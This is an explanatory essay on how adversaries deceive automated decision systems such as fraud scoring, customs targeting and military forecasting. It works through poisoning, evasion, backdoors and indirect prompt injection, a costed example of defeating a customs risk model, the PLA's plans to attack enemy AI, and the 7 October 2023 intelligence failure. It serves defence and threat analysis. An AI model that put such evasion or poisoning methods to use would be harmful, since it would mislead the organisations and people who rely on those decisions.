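# How adversaries deceive automated decision systems by hiding or falsifying data, and how organisations can defend against it

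## How an automated decision can be deceived

An automated decision system is software that turns data into a decision, a score, an alert or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to approve card payments, tax offices to choose returns for audit, employers to sort applications, and armed forces to warn of attack. Most of them contain a trained model, a program whose rules a computer has worked out from past examples. Much of the data comes from other people, including adversaries. An adversary is a person or organisation that gains from a wrong decision and acts to cause one.

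An adversary can deceive a system by manipulating only its inputs, while the software runs exactly as its makers intended. This differs from an ordinary intrusion, in which someone steals passwords or shuts down a server. Deception is far older than computers, and much of its vocabulary comes from soldiers and people who study stage magic. Most of that vocabulary also applies to machines, and the few exceptions tend to favour the adversary.

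### From event to decision

Suppose a thief buys a television with a stolen card, and the bank screens the payment. The purchase is the event. The shop's terminal turns it into a record that contains the amount, time, place and type of shop, but not the thief's face. The bank's software then joins the record to the account's history, which serves as the baseline, meaning the past behaviour that the system treats as normal. The model computes a score from the joined data, and a fixed rule converts the score into a decision. A low score lets the payment through, a high one blocks it, and a middling one sends it to a clerk. Some weeks later, the cardholder disputes the charge or fails to notice it. The bank files the payment as fraudulent or honest on that basis, and later retrains the model on the filed cases.

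An adversary can act at any of these points. The thief can spend modestly in the kind of shop the owner uses, so that the record misleads even though every item in it is true. A dishonest merchant can enter the wrong shop code. A device can report a false position, which is a form of spoofing, or sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. Someone with access to the bank's database can rewrite the history so that the purchase fits it, and a supplier can tamper with the model before the bank installs it. An accomplice can phone the clerk with a plausible story, or flood the clerk's queue so that nobody has time to check the purchase.

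Organisations can easily overlook the feedback that a model learns from. If a ring of accounts never disputes a charge, the bank records the ring's fraudulent charges as legitimate and trains the next model on them. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies tell organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data. They reason that a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

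A channel is any route by which information reaches the system, such as a sensor, a form, a database, a web page or a user report. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls such a route a conduit, and calls any point on it that summarises or slants the information a filter. The shop code is a filter because it reduces a whole shop to a few digits, and an adversary who gets those digits right doesn't need to fake the rest of the shop. The manual also says that an indicator has no effect unless an active conduit picks it up. Defenders therefore need to look for false signals only in the channels the system uses, but adversaries don't need to hide real activity that no channel covers. Adding sensors covers more of that activity but also gives adversaries more channels for false signals. John LeHockey, a Marine Corps major, wrote of military surveillance in the U.S. Naval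 Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) that an enemy who watches more closely gives the deceiver more ways to reach him.

Computer security has names for attacks on trained models. Evasion means shaping an input so that a finished model gives the wrong result, as the thief does with the modest purchases. Poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model itself becomes faulty. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model (software that reads and writes text) will read, so that it follows those instructions instead of its user's.

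Attacks differ in what the adversary must control. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning at the training stage, where the attacker must control some of the training examples and sometimes their labels. Evasion comes after deployment and requires control only of the input being judged, which any bank customer has. A backdoor attack combines the two and requires both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later presents the same pattern to trigger the error. Even outsiders can poison training data, since the feedback loop makes every customer a small supplier of it. Where developers gather examples from the open web, researchers have found that poisoning can be cheap.

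The adversary does not need to know how the model works. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard such attacks as the most practical kind because the attacker uses only the interfaces the system offers for normal use.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

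The best tool for describing how an adversary distorts the picture of events is a scheme by Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military surprise. A list of computer attacks describes only where the adversary gets in. In *Cheating*, Bell and Whaley (1982) define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality and divide it into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods under each. Their cases come from animals, war, sport and conjuring, but they describe each method by what it does to a pattern, which makes the scheme unusually easy to apply to data. Their everyday examples are given below, each with a counterpart from business records.

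| Method | What it does to the pattern | Everyday example | Counterpart in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hides) | Removes it, or blends it into the background | One particular penny among many pennies | A stolen-card purchase of ordinary size in an ordinary shop |
| Repackaging (hides) | Alters it to match something else | A fast black horse painted as a slow white one | A gambling payment under a grocer's code |
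| Dazzling (hides) | Blurs it, though everyone knows it is there | A message in cipher | One claimant under several spellings and addresses |
| Mimicking (shows) | Copies features of something real | A hunter's duck call | A sham shop with the sales rhythm of a real one |
| Inventing (shows) | Creates a new one | A forged document | A supplier that exists only on paper |
| Decoying (shows) | Adds a false alternative | A quarterback who looks left and runs right | Crude fraud on one account while money leaves another |

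Concealment covers the three hiding methods, which keep real activity out of the data or make it look ordinary. Fabrication, which covers mimicking and inventing, adds something to the data that does not exist or did not happen. Decoying is a slightly awkward fit, since the decoy may be real activity that does not matter.

Bell and Whaley argue that all showing involves hiding, but that hiding almost never involves showing. A false invoice, for example, has to hide the absence of any goods. Someone who fabricates data therefore has to make the false data convincing and also conceal what is missing, which gives a defender two places to look instead of the one left by someone who only withholds data.

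A good ruse also copies no more characteristics than the victim checks, which is why a hat on a stick will draw fire as well as a soldier does. Bell and Whaley describe a pensioner in Toronto who could not write and endorsed his monthly cheques with a thumbprint. When he died, his family told nobody, preserved the thumb and went on endorsing the cheques with it. The payments continued for some years, until a routine door-to-door survey of pensioners uncovered the fraud in 1979. The pension office had treated a matching print as proof that the man was alive, and the survey succeeded because it did not rely on the print. Many automated checks similarly accept a document upload or a phone number as a substitute for the fact they are meant to establish.

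Fabrication can work even without false data. In August 1914 the Germans attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège with about 20,000 men drawn from five corps. Belgian intelligence questioned prisoners, found all five corps among them, and concluded that it faced all five in full, some 150,000 men. The Belgians withdrew their covering infantry. Bell and Whaley give this as a case of mimicking, as does LeHockey. The inference failed because it took one soldier as proof that his whole corps was present. A fraud model uses a similar rule when it treats a few typical purchases as proof that the buyer is the rightful owner.

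According to LeHockey, Whaley ranked masking as the most effective way to hide, followed by repackaging, with dazzling as a last-ditch effort to confuse. Among the ways to show, he ranked mimicking first, inventing second and decoying last. This was a hypothesis about human victims, not a measured ranking for software. It does fit automated systems in one respect, because masking leaves nothing unusual in the data, so a system that looks only for unusual data cannot detect it.

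### Doubt and false confidence

The U.S. Army distinguishes two types of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception presents the opponent with several plausible courses of action, in the hope that they will delay, freeze or scatter their forces over the wrong places. Ambiguity-decreasing deception strengthens a belief that the opponent already holds, and leaves the decision maker "especially certain and very wrong". Army doctrine considers this second type harder to plan because it requires detailed knowledge of how the opponent collects and processes information. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, traces the distinction to the scholars Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who called the two types A-type and M-type (M for misleading).

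Both types have close counterparts in software. Raising doubt pushes a payment's score into the middle band, where the outcome depends on the bank's rule for unclear cases. If the bank lets doubtful payments through to avoid annoying its customers, the thief only has to raise doubt. If it sends them to a clerk, the thief needs enough doubtful payments to overwhelm the clerk. False confidence produces a low score, so the payment goes through without anyone looking at it. This is more dangerous for an organisation that relies on review, since review usually begins with a score that looks uncertain.

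The U.S. Army advises deceivers to work with existing beliefs wherever they can, a maxim it names after the Confederate general John Magruder. In 1944 the Allies knew that Hitler expected the invasion of France near Calais, so they reinforced that expectation, and the Germans were slow to react to the landings in Normandy. In a trained model, the baseline for what counts as normal plays the role of such an expectation. An adversary who can read or guess the baseline can act to match it, so the system passes the activity as normal.

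Software changes the target of deception. In Army doctrine, the deceiver aims at a human commander, and the enemy's sensors and analysts are normally only a means of reaching that commander. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), which draws on field visits to Ukraine, widens the target to "the human mind, the machines that humans rely on, or both". When a machine decides alone, no analyst examines the incoming data before the decision takes effect. When a person reviews the machine's alerts, the adversary may have to deceive both, which is harder because they have different weaknesses, unless the person simply agrees with the machine.

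Making an enemy believe a false story is useful only if he then acts as the deceiver wants. The British deception planner Dudley Clarke learned this in Abyssinia, early in the Second World War, when his commander wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south and move troops there. As LeHockey recounts it, the Italians believed the story but pulled back in the south and reinforced the north, where the British really meant to attack. Clarke afterwards made it a rule to ask generals what they wanted the enemy to do, not what they wanted him to think. An adversary of an automated system runs less risk of an unexpected response, because a written rule turns the score into an action and the same input will usually produce the same action again. Bell and Whaley call it a stubborn myth that a trick cannot work twice on the same victim. A trick that has worked once can keep working against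 a model that nobody has retrained or adjusted.

### How deception differs from noise and drift

Deception differs from random error because an adversary chooses errors that work in their favour. Random error, according to the NSA and its partners, may distort a single result but balances out on average. Suppose that a model misjudges one payment in a thousand. Honest customers encounter the flaw at that rate, but a thief who has worked out what the misjudged payments have in common will make only that kind, so the model's error rate on the thief's payments approaches one hundred per cent. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a system's average accuracy about how well it will perform against someone trying to beat it.

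Adversaries also disguise deception as noise. In February 1942 three German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, broke out of the French port of Brest under cover of radar jamming. Jamming would normally have alerted the British radar operators, but the Germans had jammed their stations at the same hour every day, and the operators had come to blame the atmosphere for the interference. The U.S. Army uses the case to illustrate conditioning and the more general weakness that people often miss small changes even when the changes add up to a large one.

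That observation raises a problem for some current advice on AI systems. Data drift is the ordinary process by which incoming data comes to differ from the data a model was trained on, for example when a supplier switches from miles to kilometres or a merger changes which employees open which files. Drift is not an attack, and developers deal with it by retraining. To tell drift from poisoning, the NSA and its partners suggest looking at the speed of the change, since gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This should help against a hurried adversary, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method to get past it, will go slowly. If the operator then mistakes the attack for drift and retrains on recent data, the retraining moves the baseline to where the attacker wanted it.

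Deception differs from noise and drift because it is deliberate, but no one can identify intent from a single measurement. Adversaries target the system's weaknesses, whereas noise and drift occur regardless of them. Errors that repeatedly favour the same party deserve suspicion, even if each one is small.

### What a quiet signal is worth

Concealment does its damage even when the system notices nothing, and a little probability theory shows how much. Jack Zlotnick, writing for the CIA in *A Theorem for Prediction*, observed that evidence is seldom enough to settle a question such as whether a surprise attack is coming. Usually it only moves a hypothesis up or down the scale of probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

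P(attack | quiet) = P(quiet | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(quiet)

The left side is the chance of an attack after observing a quiet period. P(attack) is the prior, the chance of an attack before observing anything. P(quiet | attack) is the chance of a quiet period when an attack is coming, and P(quiet) is the chance of a quiet period whether or not an attack is coming.

Suppose that an attack follows 5% of weeks, and that 95% of the other weeks are quiet. Suppose also that preparations are hard to hide, so only 10% of the weeks before an attack are quiet. Out of 10,000 weeks, 500 precede an attack, and 50 of those are quiet. Of the other 9,500, 9,025 are quiet. When an analyst sees a quiet week, the chance of an attack therefore falls from 5% to 50 in 9,075, or about 0.55%, so the quiet is real evidence of safety.

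Suppose the adversary now learns to conceal its preparations, so that 90% of the weeks before an attack are quiet. There are still 9,025 quiet weeks in peacetime, but 450 quiet weeks now precede an attack, so an attack follows 450 of the 9,475 quiet weeks, or 4.75%. The analyst sees the same calm as before but learns almost nothing from it. How much the analyst can learn from a quiet week depends on the ratio between the two rates of quiet. In the first case, quiet was nine and a half times as common in peace as before an attack, but in the second it is barely more common.

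The harm depends on whether the defender knows about the change. If the operators have put the 90% into their calculation, the system will report a 4.75% risk, and they will have lost a signal but not been misled. If they are still using the 10%, it will report 0.55% and understate the danger almost ninefold, and nothing in the incoming data will show the error. This is the Army's second type of deception. A long calm, like the one before Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, is reassuring only to the extent that people have reason to believe they would have seen preparations.

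Concealment makes both quiet weeks and alarms less informative. Before the concealment, a week of visible activity raised the chance of attack from 5% to about 49%. Afterwards, such a week raises the chance only to 9.5%, because most real attacks no longer cause visible activity and so a larger share of alarms are false. An adversary who cannot hide preparations can get much the same result by faking activity. If staged activity makes half of all peaceful weeks look alarming, while 90% of attacks still cause visible activity, fewer than 9% of alarms indicate a real attack.

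An adversary hides an attack best by keeping small disturbances at their ordinary rate. Only 95% of peaceful weeks are quiet, so if the adversary makes every week before an attack quiet, a quiet week becomes very slight evidence of an attack. It raises the probability of one from 5% to 5.25%.

All of these figures are illustrative, and in practice the 10% is the hardest to obtain. A defender can estimate the rate of quiet in peacetime from long experience, but has at best a handful of past attacks from which to estimate the rate before an attack. That second rate is also the only number in the calculation that the adversary can change, and they can do so on any channel they can reach.

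## Listing the inputs and who could alter them

A defender has to list all the channels that feed a decision before working out which ones an adversary can reach. It works better to start from the decision and trace each channel backwards than to start from the database register that many organisations keep. The register covers only what the organisation owns, and much of the data behind a decision comes from elsewhere.

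### Tracing a decision to its sources

The defender picks one decision, such as whether to open a shipping container, and lists every value that can change it. The defender then traces each value back through each supplier to the person or instrument that first recorded it. The country of origin in a customs database might come from a broker's software, which took it from an invoice, where the seller typed in whatever suited them. Some sources are easy to miss because they don't look like inputs, such as lookup tables, a supplier's ready-made model, the phone line that brings in tips, and the past inspection results that the office uses to retrain the model.

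A defender who traces data only to its immediate supplier may miss the point where it was corrupted. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, observes that classic cyber operations usually require access to a protected system, whereas poisoning works through ordinary practices such as scraping public datasets or reusing another developer's model. The user may see the effects in a search result or a model's output but never see the original manipulation.

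Each channel then gets a row in a table, and the defender records four things about it:

- Who produces the data, including anyone who can change it on the way.
- What an adversary would have to spend to hide from the channel, and what they would have to spend to forge it. These can differ widely. A crew can switch off a ship's transponder for nothing, but a convincing false track takes equipment and skill.
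- How someone could check the data independently. Phoning the number printed on an invoice does not count, because whoever forged the invoice chose the number.
- How long an error would stay unnoticed. An adversary who pays once for a forgery can use it until somebody finds it.

### A worked example: choosing cargo to inspect

Suppose a customs office gives each container up to 100 risk points, drawn from four channels, and opens any container that scores 50 or more. A smuggler, who rents space on another company's ship as an ordinary customer, sends one container a month. Each would score the full 100 if all the data were true, but falsifying a channel removes that channel's points. The figures are illustrative.

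| Channel | Who produces the data | Points | Cost of falsifying it, per container | Independent check | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of contents, value and origin | The shipper or its broker | 30 | $400 for false papers | Weighing or scanning the container | Until someone opens a container |
| Position reports | The ship's transponder, which the crew controls | 25 | $6,000 to bribe the crew | Satellite images, port logs | 2 weeks |
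| Shipper history | The customs office, from past declarations and inspections | 30 | $2,500 ($60,000 to buy a firm with a clean record, spread over 24 containers) | Company registers, a visit to the premises | 24 months |
| Web searches | Anyone who can publish a page | 15 | $300 ($1,800 for a sham website and reviews, spread over 6 containers) | A call to a number from an official register | 6 months |

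To get a container through unopened, a smuggler has to manipulate two of the declaration, the shipper history and the position reports, and any two are enough. The cheapest pair is the declaration and the history, at $2,900. False web pages contribute nothing, because falsifying them along with the declaration removes only 45 points and the office still opens the container. Ranking the channels by what it costs an adversary to remove a point would therefore mislead the office. It would put web searches second at $20 a point, after the declaration at about $13 but ahead of shipper history at $83 and position reports at $240.

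A more useful question is how much the price of getting through would rise if the office made one channel impossible to falsify. The answer depends on who the smuggler is. Suppose a second smuggler both runs the ship and files the declaration. This smuggler controls two channels and can falsify a position report for $300, without having to bribe the crew.

| Channel the office secures | Cheapest way through for a customer | Cheapest way through for a smuggler who runs the ship |
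|---|---|---|
| None | $2,900 | $700 |
| Declaration | $8,500 | $2,800 |
| Position reports | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Shipper history | $6,400 | $700 |
| Web searches | $2,900 | $700 |

The office should secure the declaration first and the shipper history second if the smuggler is the customer. Securing position reports would not help, because the customer was not going to alter them. If the smuggler runs the ship, position reports should come first, with the declaration a close second and shipper history last. An office that had spent its whole budget on vetting companies would have more than doubled the customer's costs but left the ship operator's unchanged. The ship operator can also make the false declaration and the false track agree, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

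The costs in such a table are guesses, but the ranking often depends on only one or two comparisons. Position reports begin to matter once falsifying one costs less than $2,500, the price per container of a clean history. The office needs to know whether the true cost is below that figure, and someone who knows the shipping trade can probably tell them.

The last column affects the ranking as much as the costs do. If the office learned to spot newly bought companies within six months instead of 24, a clean history would cost $10,000 per container. The customer would switch to bribing the crew, and the price of getting through would rise from $2,900 to $6,400 without any change to the model.

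The table also depends on the office treating a missing position report as suspicious. Many programs fill a gap with a neutral value. If the office's program gave no points for a missing report, the smuggler who runs the ship could switch off the transponder and get through for $400, the cost of the false papers.

Shipper history needs particular care because shippers can influence it through their declarations, even though the customs office compiles it. If a shipper files a false declaration and nobody opens the container, the office records a clean shipment. The history therefore depends partly on the declarations, and a defender who treats the two as independent will overestimate how much protection they give.

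### Classes of attacker

A defender who has inventoried the channels also needs a way to describe the people who might attack them. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker denies other people timely use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the result the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model itself. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets round the developer's limits on the model. The smuggler wants an integrity violation but may begin with a privacy compromise, to learn the scoring rules before spending money on forgeries.

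The taxonomy lists six capabilities, and an ordinary shipper has three of them. The shipper has what Vassilev and colleagues call testing data control, because it writes the declaration that the finished model will judge. It has query access, because it submits containers and finds out which ones the office opens. It also has some training data control, because its past shipments become examples for the next model. The fourth item, label limit, is a restriction under which an attacker can supply training examples but cannot decide whether they count as good or bad. An inspector's findings would impose that limit on the shipper, but that limit weakens if the office files every unopened container as clean. The last two, control of the model and control of the source code, belong to the company that built the system and the maintainers of any free software inside it, who should also have rows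 in the inventory.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker works from outside, while a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system would fare in the worst case. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. A former customs officer, for example, might know which features the model uses but not how it weighs them.

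In the worked example, the customer who knew the points and the threshold got through for $2,900, while a customer who knew neither would have to spend $9,200 per container falsifying all four channels to be safe. Keeping the rules secret is therefore a real defence, but it weakens over time because each container that the office opens or ignores gives the smuggler another clue about them.

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding computers to older taxonomies. Their scheme therefore excludes a smuggler who bribes a database administrator. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes more of the attacks they leave out. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on its widely used catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS divides an attack into a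 series of tactics, from reconnaissance and gaining access to the final harm, and lists ordinary intrusion steps beside those aimed at the model.

ATLAS also contains case studies, which can help a defender fill in the cost column. In one, two people in China got past the face-recognition check of a local government's tax system, set up a shell company and issued false invoices through it, collecting about $77 million. They had bought face photographs, customised phones and an app that fed the system prepared video in place of the camera's picture, all of which were available to private buyers. The catalogue mixes such crimes with researchers' demonstrations, so it is better evidence that an attack is possible than of how common it is.

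### What the official guidance and the law ask for

In May 2025, the NSA, other US agencies and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts published data security guidance that starts from much the same inventory. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources and keep a checkable record of each piece of data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. It also recommends that they compute cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and have authorised people digitally sign each revision. Other measures it covers are access controls, encryption, secure storage and deletion, and risk assessments repeated as threats change.

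These measures protect data after an organisation has received it. In the customs example, they would make it much harder for an insider to rewrite a shipper's history. They would do little to stop a smuggler from signing a false declaration, because a signature proves only who sent a document and that nobody has altered it since. Provenance still helps when the office discovers one lie and needs to find everything else from the same source.

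Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a broader duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs will shape its later inputs, which is a problem with the shipper history.

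*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) observes that a model's output can change for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that the cause may lie in the model, its input or its training data. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar distinction, with one paragraph on errors and faults and another on attacks. A plain lie does not fit easily into either category. A shipper, for example, is authorised to submit a declaration, and a model that gives a low score to a harmless-sounding cargo has made no mistake about the data it was given. It is unclear from the wording whether a provider must guard against such lies.

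The duty does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The EU Council gave both dates in a June 2026 statement, which the EU's diplomatic service published under the title *Artificial Intelligence*.

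Even then, the rules will not cover many systems that face determined adversaries. The Act exempts military AI, and it leaves software for detecting financial fraud out of its high-risk category for credit scoring. Under one of its recitals, systems that customs offices use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. Operators of such systems can still use Article 15 as a checklist, because its list of attacks is sound even where the article is not binding.

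### The attacker's own list

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have drawn up a comparable list from the attacker's side. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the newspaper *PLA Daily* described in May 2025 how to attack an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power. The plan is to attack the data by injecting junk, slipping in corrupted examples and changing what the sensors pick up. The PLA would attack the algorithms with crafted inputs and logical tricks that exploit a model's weak spots and send it on fruitless searches. It would attack computing power with physical and cyber strikes on data centres and their links, and with floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processing capacity. *PLA Daily* argued that the most reliable method is to hit all three at once.

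The first two parts match the defender's tables fairly well. Data corresponds to the channels, and algorithms to evasion by someone who knows the model. Computing power is missing from the customs inventory. Suppose the office can open 20 containers a day and 15 normally score above the threshold, so inspectors open all of them. If the smuggler's associates send 85 harmless containers with deliberately suspicious papers, 100 score above the threshold. If inspectors choose 20 of these at random, a container of contraband has a four in five chance of passing even though the model scored it correctly. An inventory should therefore record how many cases the system and its staff can handle, and what happens to the rest.

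An adversary who follows the advice to attack everything at once also exploits the way organisations divide their work. In a bank or ministry, one department may manage the data, a supplier the model and a third party the servers, and each may see only a minor fault. Someone therefore has to keep the complete list of inputs and who could alter them.

All this is evidence of what the PLA wants its forces to attempt, but only weak evidence of how well they would do. In the exercise at Zhurihe that Defense One describes, decoys drew out the attackers' guns, but both sides were Chinese. The PLA also takes the threat to its own systems seriously. Defense One reports that commanders practise overruling bad advice from a machine in drills, and that recent rules cover how units collect, label and track data.

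### Public data as a target

Some of the PLA's planned systems would depend on data that anyone can publish. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests the PLA made to companies for AI-related products in 2023 and 2024. Some requests were for decision systems that would forecast natural disasters, unrest and political tension from news reports, social media posts and business data. Other systems would combine maps with locations from news reports, commercial vendors and government sources. Several requests called for analysis of public sentiment across the whole internet to guide the handling of emergencies.

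The requests show what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of them led to a working system. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The motive seems likely to last, however. The PLA distrusts its own officers' judgement and sees such systems as a way to compensate. It may therefore be slow to let them overrule the machine, and Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such systems could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

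A system of this kind takes in data from a very large number of producers, and that data is easy to forge. An opponent can mislead it by publishing material where the system will collect it, without breaking into a Chinese network. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that as AI takes over the analysis of large bodies of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy, and that the effects on civilians who use data could be profound. The paper does not limit this to China, noting that the United States, Russia and Israel are also adopting AI for military decisions.

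Data poisoning aimed at armed forces can also harm civilians, because both use the same data. A false report about a port closure, planted to mislead a military forecast, would also reach insurers, freight companies and the customs office's web searches. *Year Ahead 2026*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, says that armed forces and civilians mix, reuse and share datasets, so poisoning them can affect infrastructure or humanitarian systems that nobody meant to attack. Armed forces also depend on civilian data. The institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

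For a channel that draws on the open web, the inventory should record how many separate producers supply the information used in a typical answer. There may be very few, even when the system collects millions of pages. A search for a little-known shipping company may return five pages, all written by the company, and a forecast about one small harbour may rest on two local news sites. A few false reports matter less when the system measures something that many people observe, such as the mood of a large country, because true reports far outnumber them.

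Public data can mislead a system even when nobody intends it. Probasco and colleagues point out that the United States may have to rethink how it sends military and diplomatic signals if software in Beijing interprets them. A government that moves ships as a warning wants the other side to interpret this correctly, but if others fill the same channels with false reports, the software may discount the warning or mistake it for something worse.

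## Hostile intentions hidden behind routine activity

Anyone preparing an attack or a fraud has to do things that others could notice, such as gathering people, moving money or copying files. Forging data to hide these preparations costs money and can go wrong, so an adversary often does better to leave the data accurate and make the preparations look routine.

### Three ways to look routine

An adversary can avoid the monitored channel, for instance by using couriers when the other side listens to phones. This leaves a gap in the defender's data, which does the adversary no harm as long as nobody expected anything there. Alternatively, the adversary can imitate ordinary behaviour. An employee who means to steal a customer list can copy it during working hours, a few pages a day, from folders that colleagues also open. The system records every step but flags none as unusual.

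An adversary can also repeat a warning sign harmlessly until nobody treats it as a warning. Soldiers call this conditioning, and the daily jamming that covered the German warships in 1942 is an example. Conditioning changes the defender's baseline of normal activity, unlike imitation or leaving the monitored channel, which only work around it. It takes longer than those methods, and the adversary has to keep showing the defender the real sign, which somebody may take seriously. But the adversary also learns how the defender reacts.

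### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, used all of these methods against Israel. On 7 October 2023 thousands of its fighters broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Hanauer and Connell (2024) reconstructed the intelligence failure, largely from press reports, in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports that the Israeli army finished its own inquiry in February 2025 but released only a summary.

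Hamas kept its plan to a small circle of leaders. They passed orders in person or by courier, avoided computers and mobile phones, and talked over wired telephone lines. This made their communications much harder for Israel to intercept.

Israel had also stopped watching some channels that Hamas still used. In 2021 Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, cut its staff on Gaza and paused coverage at night and at weekends. It had also given up listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort. The attackers struck early on a Saturday and used handheld radios to coordinate. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the army inquiry found that the unit had for years tracked mainly senior leaders and not the lower ranks. Hamas had briefed dozens of operatives by Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and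 thousands overnight, and one fighter had time to phone his family and say goodbye.

Hamas also behaved like a government that wanted calm. In May 2023 it gave Israel intelligence on Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, which was then exchanging fire with the Israeli army. Hanauer and Connell think Hamas did this to strengthen what Israelis call the *conceptzia*, the belief that Hamas had neither the means nor the wish to fight a large war. Israeli leaders already held that belief, so Hamas only had to avoid giving them reason to doubt it.

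The conditioning took place mostly at the border, where Hamas encouraged demonstrations at the fence so that large crowds would become normal and a gathering of attackers would not stand out. The army inquiry found that Hamas had revived the protests in the month before the attack as a deliberate deception, according to Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. During several exercises, Hamas members had also activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them more reliable communications inside Israel. Several dozen members activated such cards again six hours before the attack. Senior officers discussed the activations on a call that night, remembered the exercises and left the border's readiness unchanged.

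Hamas may have activated the SIM cards earlier as practice, without intending to deceive. Goldenberg reports that Hamas came close to launching the attack on three earlier occasions and put it off for reasons the army does not know. If any of the earlier activations took place on one of those occasions, Israel had classified real preparations for an attack as drills. A model trained on such a record would learn to classify the activations as harmless.

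Israeli intelligence received at least five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and unusual movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers explained away each sign, mainly on the grounds that something similar had happened before. That reasoning gives too little weight to the signs appearing together. If each of five unrelated signs appeared on one ordinary night in ten, all five would appear together on only one night in 100,000. The real signs were related, since an exercise could produce several of them at once, so the true rate must be much higher. The officers still needed to know how often all five had appeared together, which they could not learn from the precedents for each sign.

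Israeli officers also misread the quiet at the Gaza fence. Riots had taken place there on Fridays throughout the summer, but there were none on Friday 6 October. "The border was so quiet that I had nothing to write," a duty officer told the army's investigators. Some commanders took the chance to go on leave. Hamas had made a mistake by letting the usual disturbances stop, but the change did not alert the Israelis because they had come to treat a crowded border as routine and an empty one as reassuring.

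Officials also held back information to protect their sources. Hamas watched Israeli troop movements, and officials feared that any visible reaction would reveal that Israel had detected the group's activity. The 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division therefore stayed at normal readiness, and 157 of them died in the fighting. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its sources, and that an alert would probably have gone out if any one authority had seen all the signs together.

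Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a border barrier with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Hamas had studied the sensors, and its fighters immediately destroyed them or cut their power. According to Hanauer and Connell, it remains unclear whether the army had ever assessed how vulnerable the sensors were or planned for losing them.

### Whether reliance on technology caused the failure

One common explanation is that Israel trusted its technology too much. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, write that technical collection seemed to give Israel a complete view of Gaza and reduced its reliance on human sources. There is evidence for this. The army had closed the unit that monitored Arabic-language social media, and it had three battalions at the Gaza border against 35 in the West Bank. Politics explains much of that imbalance,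 but the border barrier made it easier to accept.

The explanation does not account for the many warnings Israel received. More than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan, which the army code-named Jericho Wall, and the attack followed it almost exactly. According to the army inquiry, Israel first learned of the plan in 2018. Senior officers considered the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas battalions were practising the seizure of Israeli villages twice a week, and wrote that they were preparing for "the real thing". A superior called the scenario imaginary. A human source in Gaza warned of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, but the source's handlers decided they would hear more if it were true.

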